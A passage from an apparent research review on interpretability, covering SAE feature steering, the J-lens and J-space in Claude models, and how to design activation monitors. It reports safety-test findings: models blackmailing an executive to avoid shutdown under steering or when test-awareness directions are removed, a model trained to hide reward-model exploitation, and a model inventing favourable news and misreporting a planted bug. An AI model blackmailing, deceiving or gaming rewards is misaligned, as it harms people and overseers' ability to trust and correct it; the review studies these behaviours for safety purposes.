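Goel and colleagues also applied the method to blackmail, a behaviour that matters for safety. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use as leverage. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers tested whether amplifying a feature related to desperation could change that.

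Several features looked suitable based on the passages that activated them and the tokens they promoted. Most led to features for discussing desperation, but one led to features for experiencing and acting on it. Of these features, only that one made the model blackmail the person when amplified.

The result is striking, but it comes from one scenario and one successful feature. It shows that amplifying the feature can cause blackmail, but not that the feature is responsible when an unsteered model blackmails someone. The natural next experiment would be to inhibit the feature in those cases. Goel and colleagues also don't report what else the steering changed. For monitoring, the finding suggests shortening the list of candidates by dropping the discussion features, since an alarm on any of them could go off whenever a user asked about a desperate character in a novel.

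### Choosing features by their effect on the output

The output itself is one destination, and it is easier to check than a list of later features. Arad and colleagues first find the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most strongly promotes. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and see whether the model becomes more likely to produce those tokens. For the highest-ranked of the 20, let $r$ be its rank among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ its probability. The output score is the increase caused by steering in

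$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The calculation takes only one run of the model per feature and requires no labelled examples.

Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's tokens. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain is to be expected, because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

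Output features are mostly in the last third of the layers and have few later layers to influence, so many of the features that steer best probably have a small fan-out. Arad and colleagues didn't count connections, but their result is evidence against using fan-out to choose features for steering. Even among features in the later layers, whose fan-out is similarly limited, selecting by output score raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

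Liu and Deng paired features whose contributions were roughly the same size. One feature in each pair had weights that pointed to a coherent set of output tokens, such as variants of "freezer" and "cold". The other had no coherent set of tokens, but it came from the same layer, was active at the same position and had a direction of matching length. Removing the feature with the coherent set changed the predicted token's score more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for these features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched ones. This shows that a feature's weights are a good guide to what it will affect, but not that features with coherent sets have larger effects overall, since the matched features may have acted on something else.

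Choosing the single best feature may also be the wrong aim. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features whose activity correlates most with a behaviour does not give the best steering. SAEs often split one concept among several features, and those that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well.

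### Feature steering and simpler methods

Even a well-chosen feature has to compete with methods that need no features at all. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that asks a model to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it follows the instruction ($I$), includes the concept ($C$) and is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

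$$\frac{3}{1/I + 1/C + 1/F}$$

An answer that scores zero on any of the three measures scores zero overall, so a method gains nothing by repeating the concept until the text becomes incoherent.

The table gives the scores Arad and colleagues report for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. The difference-in-means method steers with the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept.

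| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selection clearly helped, but it explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, most of the gain over the original benchmark was present before Arad and colleagues filtered any features, so that part must come from other differences in how they steered. The filtered averages probably also cover an easier set of concepts, because the filter discards weak features without replacing them with better ones for the same concepts.

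In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered models with SAE features nearly as well as with LoRA. They labelled features by matching their activity to the tags people had put on online forum posts, such as "baseball", and dropped features with low output scores. They kept the 50 best feature-label pairs and set the steering strength separately for each, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all. Prompting still performed better. Their result shows how well the best features can perform, but not how often a developer would find a good feature for a concept chosen in advance.

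Prompting is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants a model to talk about baseball. The comparison is less relevant to safety, where the developer often wants to stop the model from doing what the user asks. AxBench tests adding concepts, and a feature that does this poorly might still be useful for blocking them.

### Collateral damage and selectivity

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues amplified features linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model became better at resisting attempts to talk it into harmful answers, but its scores on general benchmarks fell, even though the questions were harmless and had no obvious connection to refusal. Evidently, either the refusal features also connected to parts of the model that do other things, or the steering was strong enough to disturb the model in general.

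Some newer interventions act only when something seems to be going wrong. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues described an "assistant axis", a direction that separates a model's usual helpful persona from the other characters it can play. They measured the normal range of activations along this direction and capped any that moved too far from the assistant end. This roughly halved the rate of harmful answers to prompts that tried to change the model's persona, with little effect on tests of general ability. The axis is very broad, since it concerns the model's whole character. The effect on general ability may have been small because the cap leaves activations alone while they stay within the normal range. If so, a broad feature can be a reasonable place to intervene, as long as the intervention is rare.

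A simple way to compare such results is by their selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{wanted change}}{\text{unwanted change}}$$

If an intervention lowers the rate of harmful answers by 40 percentage points and a general test score by 2 points, its selectivity is 20. This ratio leaves out damage to any ability that the test doesn't measure. It also becomes very large when the measured damage is close to zero, and it can change with the strength of the intervention. Comparisons are fairest between interventions that achieve the same wanted change.

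Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect grammatical mistakes, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. If such a feature lowers the probability a model gives to a faulty sentence, removing it should raise that probability and hardly change the probability of a correct one. Hardy and Padó tested for both effects, and also checked whether faulty sentences gained more than correct ones.

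Most ablations had the intended effect, but they usually affected correct sentences too. In GPT-2, removing 15 features that were more active on mistakes in subject–verb agreement raised the log-probability of faulty sentences by 0.26 and of correct ones by 0.23, a selectivity of only about 1.1. For agreement between words such as "these" and their nouns, the figures were 0.19 and 0.05, a selectivity of about 4. Across 13 kinds of mistake in six models, only one of the 78 combinations passed all three checks with statistical significance. Removing a single feature didn't solve the problem. Hardy and Padó chose the features based on when they were active, which may be why so few had a specific effect, though the SAEs may also have failed to isolate the right ones.

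The table shows which studies measured both kinds of change.

| Study | Wanted change | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy and Padó | Faulty sentences become more likely | Correct sentences change |
| Arad and colleagues | More of the feature's tokens | Higher perplexity |
| *AxBench* | Concept appears | Less fluent, or instruction ignored |
| O'Brien and colleagues | More resistance to harmful requests | Lower benchmark scores |
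| Lu and colleagues | Fewer harmful answers | Lower benchmark scores |
| Goel and colleagues | Changed answer, or blackmail | Not measured |
| Zheng and colleagues | Not measured | Lower MMLU accuracy |

Arad and colleagues chose the steering strength for each feature by dividing a measure of success by perplexity, which is a form of selectivity. But perplexity and fluency only measure whether the text still reads well. A steered model could still write fluent prose after losing the ability to do arithmetic.

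Among the researchers in the table, only Zheng and colleagues selected units by their number of connections, and they did not target a particular behaviour. A proper test of the third view would ablate features that lead to the same behaviour, some with many connections and some with few, and compare the damage when the ablations change that behaviour by the same amount.

### The targets of successful drugs

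Drug developers face a similar problem, because a drug has to change a disease without doing too much harm to the rest of the body. *Structure of Protein Interaction Networks and Their Implications on Drug Design* (Hase, Tanaka and colleagues, 2009) found that most drug targets in a network of 3,023 human proteins had a moderate number of partners. Targets had slightly more partners than average (4.74 compared with 4.06), but almost none had more than 31. The most connected target, a protein called Src, had 41. If hubs were the best places to intervene, successful drugs should tend to act on the most connected proteins instead.

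Targets of cancer drugs were an exception, averaging 7.82 partners, compared with 4.24 for targets of other drugs. Hase and colleagues suggest that targeting highly connected cancer proteins may mean accepting major side effects.

Mora and Donaldson (2012), in *Effects of protein interaction data integration, representation and reliability*, also found that a protein's number of partners only weakly predicted whether it was a drug target. Half of all drug targets had fewer than nine partners. Viacava Follis (2021), in *Centrality of drug targets in protein networks*, compared 80 targets of approved, selective drugs with 1,743 proteins that researchers had explored as targets. The approved targets had more partners overall, but not in most comparisons within the same class of protein. More consistently, they shared fewer of their partners with other proteins. Viacava Follis suggests that such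 a protein may be the gateway to a separate part of the network, where other proteins are less able to compensate for the drug. Whether a protein is a gateway depends on where its connections lead and whether there are other routes to the same place.

Drug targets, like essential proteins, may have more known partners partly because researchers study them more, as Viacava Follis warns, so these comparisons probably favour hubs.

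Side effects are more clearly linked to how connected a drug's target proteins are. *Target Essentiality and Centrality Characterize Drug Side Effects* reports that drugs with many side effects tend to act on proteins with high degree and betweenness. It also finds that side effects are related to the number of essential proteins a drug acts on, but not to the total number of proteins it acts on. Where a protein is active in the body also matters. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that trials were about 1.3 times as likely to stop over safety concerns if the target gene was active across many tissues, and less likely than usual if it was active mainly in particular ones.

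## Whether a widely read representation can carry specific content

The hub neurons of Qwen2.5 seemed generic largely because the same ones appeared for nearly every text. Some widely read representations are more specific. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe the J-space, a set of representations in the company's Claude models built from directions that many later parts of the model read. Each direction stands for one token, such as "spider" or "France", and different directions are active in different passages.

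A representation can be both widely read and specific, because the number of model parts that use it does not determine what it represents. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate reviews invited by Anthropic. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why a model might develop such representations. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at once, before later text determines which of them are needed. Many names lead to "basketball" and many kinds of sentence could use it, so having one consistent direction for the concept in each layer is efficient. Nanda adds that a concept that only one circuit uses may not need a shared direction.

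### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of the tokens it makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change $\delta$ to this vector passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. The change at position $t'$ is approximately

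$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian, and it differs from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues average it over all pairs of positions with $t' \geq t$ in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's own last steps, which rescale the vector, multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each token, and turn the scores into probabilities:

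$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one text. For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

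Two older methods are worse at finding such intermediate steps. The logit lens skips the matrix $J_\ell$, which amounts to assuming that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. It works in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens trains a linear map to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer without the steps that lead to it. On a question whose answer was "red" because the planet was Mars, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens showed "red" from the early middle layers onward.

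### From the lens to the J-space

If $w_i$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $i$, the J-lens vector for that token is $v_i = J_\ell^\top w_i$. There are more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the residual stream, so some combination of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many vectors a combination may use. The J-space at a layer is the set of all points

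$$x = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

where $S$ is any set of at most $k$ tokens, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

The J-space is therefore not a feature or a group of neurons. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote another of the reviews, point out that its directions use the same units that carry everything else. Each J-lens vector can spread over many coordinates, so a search for hubs among single coordinates, like the one in Qwen2.5, could easily miss the J-space.

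The lens's readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they show only the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between the workspace, after a theory Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, which holds that the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and their evidence for broadcast can be judged without settling that question.

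### How widely the model reads the J-space

The first measurement concerns the MLP layers. Gurnee and colleagues fed each direction $v$ from one layer into the next layer's MLP by itself and compared the size of the output with the median for random directions $r$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\|\text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\|}{\text{median}_r\,\|\text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(r)\|}$$

In the workspace layers, the gain of J-lens vectors rose to about 10, compared with about 1 for the directions that individual MLP neurons write. In normal use a direction is always combined with others, so the real amplification may differ. A large output also doesn't show that many neurons responded, since a few could produce it.

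An appendix to the paper comes closer to measuring fan-out. Gurnee and colleagues group SAE features by how closely they align with the J-space. They pass each feature's direction through the lens to get a score for every token, and measure alignment by the kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. They took 2,000 features from each of six groups, ranging from the most aligned 1% to the least aligned half. For each MLP neuron, they then found the feature whose direction best matched the neuron's input weights. If alignment made no difference, each group would supply the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the most aligned group supplied it for up to 42%, and the least aligned for 6%.

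Because the samples were equal in size, a feature in the top group was the best match for seven times as many neurons, on average, as one in the bottom group. Gurnee and colleagues also used a second measure that included every close match, not just the best one. For each direction, they summed the squared cosines with all neurons that matched it more closely than 99.9% of matches with random directions. This sum also rose steadily with alignment.

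These results are hard to reconcile with the view that hubs are generic. Most of the least aligned features concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a piece of code, the first digit of a page range or the heading of a section. Those features had the fewest connections to neurons, while the more connected ones tended to stand for a nameable concept. Frequent activity doesn't explain the difference. In the second half of the workspace, J-space features were active less often than average, although more strongly. The connection measures also use only weights, so unlike TWERA, they don't favour frequently active features.

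There is a more serious objection, which Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long make in the third review. The J-lens may find widely broadcast vectors because it looks for vectors with large effects. The formula for $v_i$ supports them. Any matrix is a sum of terms that each turn one input direction $r_m$ into one output direction $u_m$ with strength $\sigma_m$, so

$$J_\ell = \sum_m \sigma_m\,u_m r_m^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_i = \sum_m \sigma_m\,(u_m \cdot w_i)\,r_m$$

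J-lens vectors are therefore weighted towards the input directions with the largest $\sigma_m$, which affect the final layer most. This alone could explain some of the tenfold gain. A good control would be directions that affect the final layer just as strongly but favour no particular token.

The objection applies less to the comparison between SAE features. The SAE was trained without the lens, and kurtosis doesn't change when all of a feature's scores are multiplied by a constant, so the grouping doesn't directly favour features with large effects. The most aligned features also had the highest gain, and in the early workspace layers they had higher gain than the J-lens vectors. This suggests that the lens finds the widely read directions only approximately.

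### Attention heads that relay the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that amplify J-lens vectors and copy them faithfully from one token position to another. A copy is faithful if it resembles the original vector more than it resembles other J-lens vectors. The researchers called the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers broadcast heads. These heads scored much higher on both measures than the best heads for a randomly rotated version of the J-lens vectors. Rotation preserves the angles between the vectors, so their arrangement relative to one another can't explain the difference.

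They then set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Measurement | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens tokens that stayed in the top 25, at the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Reports of an injected concept (54% with all heads intact) | 9% | No decrease |

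For the last row, Gurnee and colleagues added the J-lens vector for a concept such as lightning while the model read the user's message, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Without the broadcast heads, it could rarely name the concept. Its next-token prediction rarely changed, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

The effect on the J-space itself was smaller. Even at the worst-affected layers, two-thirds of its top tokens remained, so other heads or local computation must supply much of its content. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence from these heads inconclusive because the scores are averages over the J-lens vectors, so a head could score well while relaying only some of them or copying them imperfectly.

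### Contents that change with the text

To estimate how much the J-space holds at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, the median was about 25 vectors. These explained less than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents at any moment lies outside the J-space.

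Twenty-five vectors do not necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 tokens at any point across all the workspace layers, and only one or two were in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared among the top tokens within the first few items, including those it had not yet read. The vectors seem to have represented the category jointly. When a single colour followed eight animals, colours filled the readout and most of the animals disappeared from it.

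The same widely read format held animals at one comma and colours at the next, which a constant hub could not do. Its contents therefore meet the condition that a monitor's reading must vary with what the model is processing.

The lens's readouts also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the lens never showed "adjective". When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" or a related token appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model evidently used the information both times but represented the word "adjective" in the J-space only when it had to name the part of speech. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

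Dehaene and Naccache asked whether concepts enter the J-space gradually or all at once, since their theory predicts a sharp switch. In response, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, activations changed fairly smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. A switch also appeared outside the J-space, but it was slightly less sharp and took more layers to develop.

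### Swapping one concept for another

The best evidence that the contents are specific comes from exchanging them. For a source concept $s$ and a target concept $t$, let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ be the matrix with the two J-lens vectors as columns. Gurnee and colleagues read off the activation's two coordinates, exchange them and write the result back:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping spider for ant changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name was in the prompt. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

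Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "ant", took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, such as "6", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use the concept before it has the answer, which suggests that swapping the concept doesn't work merely because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6".

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a representation can be widely read and still carry specific content. They made the same vector swap in prompts that asked different questions about the same item. Replacing France with China made the model give China's capital, language and continent, so several circuits must read the same vector. They tried 16 questions, four each about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps per question.

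The swap produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for numbers, so the result for countries isn't typical. Success was more common when the original concept's J-lens vector was strongly present before the swap. The swap may have failed on numbers because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them inside it along directions that the lens doesn't find.

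Gurnee and colleagues also found concept directions without the lens, by comparing average activations, and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The table gives the success rates for swaps along each part. In the first test, the model had to name an item it was thinking of, and success meant the swapped-in item was among its five most likely answers. In the second, it had to answer two-step questions, and success meant the new answer ranked first.

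| Direction of the swap | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for about 6 or 7% of the direction's variance in the first test and 10 to 15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. A probe trained on the full activation could easily rely on the other 85% or more, which the model hardly uses for these tasks.

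The drawback for control is that the same swap changes France's capital, language and continent, just as the hub moves all its leaves. That might help a developer who wanted to remove the concept of a nerve agent from everything the model was computing. But a developer who wanted the model to discuss the agent's history and not its synthesis would need to intervene later in the computation, where the circuits for the two tasks separate.

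### What the lens shows in audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts from safety tests, including one of the blackmail scenario described earlier. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at those about an executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news that the assistant would be shut down. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as artificial.

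To see whether this recognition affected its behaviour, they removed the J-lens directions of 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the workspace layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually on ethical grounds.

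Nanda objects that the intervention may work partly by suppressing words. A J-lens vector is defined as a direction that makes the model more likely to output a particular token, so removing it makes that token less likely. If the model can't easily write that it is being tested, its later reasoning may change even if it still detects the test internally. Nanda still expects some effect beyond word suppression, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

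The published figures allow a rough check. The model didn't mention a test in about 52 of the unaltered runs and about 175 of the runs with the directions removed. Of all the altered runs, 13 led to blackmail, or around 7%. If not mentioning the test were all that mattered, about four of the 52 unaltered runs should have led to blackmail. None did, and the chance of that would be about 2%. This supports Nanda's expectation, although runs of the same prompt aren't independent and the runs with no mention of a test may have differed in other ways. A cleaner experiment would block the 28 tokens in the output and leave the activations unchanged.

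This objection doesn't apply to cases without an intervention. In one, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and the model ignored them and made up more favourable research news. When applied to the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate it. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading, and considers the lens most useful for suggesting such hypotheses and less useful for confirming them.

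In another test, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens readout at the start of its responses, even when the question was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem. They never appeared in a version without the hidden objective, and the logit lens didn't reveal them even in the model with that objective. An auditor can't use a signal that is present on every prompt to identify which responses to worry about, but can use it to detect that something is wrong with the model. Nanda was impressed but warned that such narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, so the method may work less well on ordinary models.

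Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an AI investigator to judge 18 claims about what was going on inside a model in six transcripts. A language model scored the investigator's answers and evidence out of 10. In four transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the lens as with a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in sentences and needs more compute. It did worse with the lens on a case of reward hacking (4.5 against 10.0) and one where the model unexpectedly replied in Russian (6.0 against 9.9). The correct answers had come from work with the autoencoder, so the comparison favoured that tool.

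The lens can show only single tokens, which is part of the difficulty. It shows "blackmail" as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. An extension that averages activations from passages leading up to a chosen word can recover "blackmail" whole. However, someone has to pick the vocabulary in advance, and the extension sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer, as the tuned lens does.

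### Changing the contents by training

A developer can also change what enters the J-space without intervening while the model runs. Gurnee and colleagues stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They trained it only on the reflections and never asked for one in later tests.

In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after a transcript in which an agent looked for bugs in some code, found none and planted one. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. After training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model answered. Removing the directions of 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original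 model's at 0.25.

In a second test, which gave the model a role with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 directions raised it to 0.23, but also raised the original model's score to 0.48, so this result is less clear than the first. Nanda's point about suppressed words also applies here, since an honest answer is likely to contain words like "honestly". Still, the first test is a good example of an intervention through widely read representations that changed one kind of behaviour. Neither test measured whether the model lost other abilities.

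### A replication on Qwen

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from 25 texts and left out the first four tokens of each because the activations there were unusually large. Such large activations could also have distorted the hub graphs of Qwen2.5.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
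| Division of the layers into early, workspace and late | Similar but less clear |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediate steps in other languages, and in text with typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planned rhymes and mental arithmetic | Not replicated |

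Nanda notes that the failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. The result for two-step questions matters more, because it bears on whether the swapped vector carries the intermediate concept or part of the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. In Claude, the difference in timing between the two swaps counts against that explanation.

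Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate steps in a shared space and that the lens gives useful access to it, but is less sure about the details of the space's structure. The replication doesn't include the measurements of MLP gain, neuron connections or broadcast heads, so the evidence that the J-space is widely read comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. Repeating those measurements on Qwen would be straightforward, since they need only the weights and the lens, plus an SAE for some.

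Butlin and colleagues also question whether the J-space is one thing. They accept that it contains representations the model can report and reason with, but these might reach later circuits by many unrelated mechanisms. If so, the J-space would be more like a collection of separate hubs than a single place to put a monitor. The lens could still read all the representations, but a developer couldn't assume that a method that works for representations of countries would also work for those of numbers.

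### Fan-out as a way to find such representations

Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space by looking for representations that the model was ready to put into words, and only then measured how widely other parts of the model read them. Their results show that representations chosen this way tend to be well connected, but not that well-connected representations tend to have specific, nameable content.

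Their figures for neurons show how large the difference could be. They drew equal samples from all six groups of SAE features, but the most aligned group makes up 1% of the dictionary and the least aligned group makes up half. If features in the full dictionary were the best match for neurons at the same relative rates as in the samples, the most aligned 1% would be the best match for about 4 to 6% of neurons, and the least aligned half for about 31 to 40%. These are ranges because the published figures give only limits on the rates for the four middle groups. The aligned features would therefore have far more than their share of connections, but most connections would still belong to other features.

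This calculation concerns connections in general, not the features at the top of the ranking, which could be mostly J-space features or a few generic ones with enormous fan-out. High kurtosis doesn't guarantee useful content either, because features that merely promote the next token also have it. To test fan-out as a search rule, researchers would have to reverse the procedure. They would rank all the features in a layer by their connections to later neurons, take the top 1%, and count how many stand for a concept that changes with the text.

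Until someone does this, a developer looking for a representation of deception has better reason to start with the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "secretly" than with a list of hubs. Fan-out could then help the developer choose among those vectors, since a concept that many circuits read is more likely to affect what the model does next.

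## Whether a monitor should read from hubs

A monitor has to separate a few dangerous cases from many ordinary ones. A feature helps with this to the extent that it behaves differently in the two kinds of case. The number of later features that take input from it is not a factor, although it might still help identify which features the monitor should read.

### How much one reading can tell

Let $F$ be a feature's reading and $Y$ the fact of interest, such as whether a request is harmful. The information that the reading gives about $Y$, in bits, is

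$$I(F;Y) = H(F) - H(F \mid Y) \leq H(F)$$

Here $H(F)$ is the entropy of the reading, or how unpredictable it is, and $H(F \mid Y)$ is how unpredictable it remains once $Y$ is known. A feature that is equally active on every token has zero entropy, so it carries no information. For any other feature, the entropy is only an upper limit on the information the reading carries about $Y$.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever its feature is active. The table compares two invented features.

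| | Hub | Narrow feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active on harmful requests | 90% | 60% |
| Active on harmless requests | 30% | 0.1% |
| Correct alarms per 100,000 requests | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms per 100,000 requests | 29,970 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.3% | 37.5% |
| Entropy of the reading | 0.88 bits | 0.017 bits |
| Information about harm | 0.0011 bits | 0.0048 bits |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

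Someone checking the hub's alarms by hand would read 334 requests for every harmful one, compared with fewer than three for the narrow feature. The hub has about fifty times the narrow feature's entropy but gives only a quarter as much information about harm, because most of its variation is unrelated to harm.

The last row is important for interpreting research on monitors. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. It doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are, so two features with the same AUC can produce very different numbers of false alarms.

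The example assumes that the hub is less selective than the narrow feature. A real hub might be much more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and a higher threshold would then remove most of the false alarms. A feature with a high fan-out could also be as selective as the narrow one, since the J-space contains directions that are both widely read and specific. But a feature that is often strongly active on harmless requests makes a poor alarm by itself, regardless of its connections.

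### Probes that combine many directions

A trained probe doesn't have to rely on one feature. Suppose two hubs both become more active as a text gets longer, and one of them also becomes slightly more active when the text is harmful:

$$F_1 = C + S, \qquad F_2 = C$$

Here $C$ is the effect of length and $S$ is the effect of harm. Neither hub is a good monitor alone, because $C$ varies much more than $S$. But a probe that computes $F_1 - F_2$ recovers $S$ exactly, so generic hubs can contribute to a good monitor. A probe can equally well use directions that no later layer reads, so a good monitor doesn't need features with high fan-out.

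This freedom makes probes harder to interpret. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test called a control task. They gave each word a random label, the same one every time the word appeared, and trained probes to predict the labels. The model couldn't have represented these labels, so a probe that predicted them well must have memorised each word's label. High accuracy on a real task is convincing only if the same kind of probe does much worse on a control task. A monitor that had memorised the vocabulary of its harmful training examples would miss a harmful request worded differently.

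Passing this test shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In the experiment on Gemma-2-9B, for example, the features most aligned with a truthfulness probe were mostly not the ones that affected the model's answers. For some monitors, such as one that detects when a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, it is enough that the information is present. Whether the model uses the information matters more when a developer wants to know what the model is about to do.

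### The case for reading directions the model acts on

A developer might prefer to monitor directions the model acts on, because the features for discussing desperation differ from those for acting on it. A probe trained on the topic of blackmail could raise an alarm when a model summarises a novel about it, while a direction that leads the model to commit blackmail might stay inactive.

Information theory gives some support to this idea. If everything that a later feature $G$ knows about $Y$ has to come through $F$, then

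$$I(G;Y) \leq I(F;Y)$$

A true chokepoint is therefore at least as informative as anything that depends on it alone. But the inequality holds only if $G$ gets all its information about $Y$ from $F$, and a high fan-out doesn't guarantee this. The inequality also concerns the exact value of $F$, which may hold the information in a form that no simple threshold can extract.

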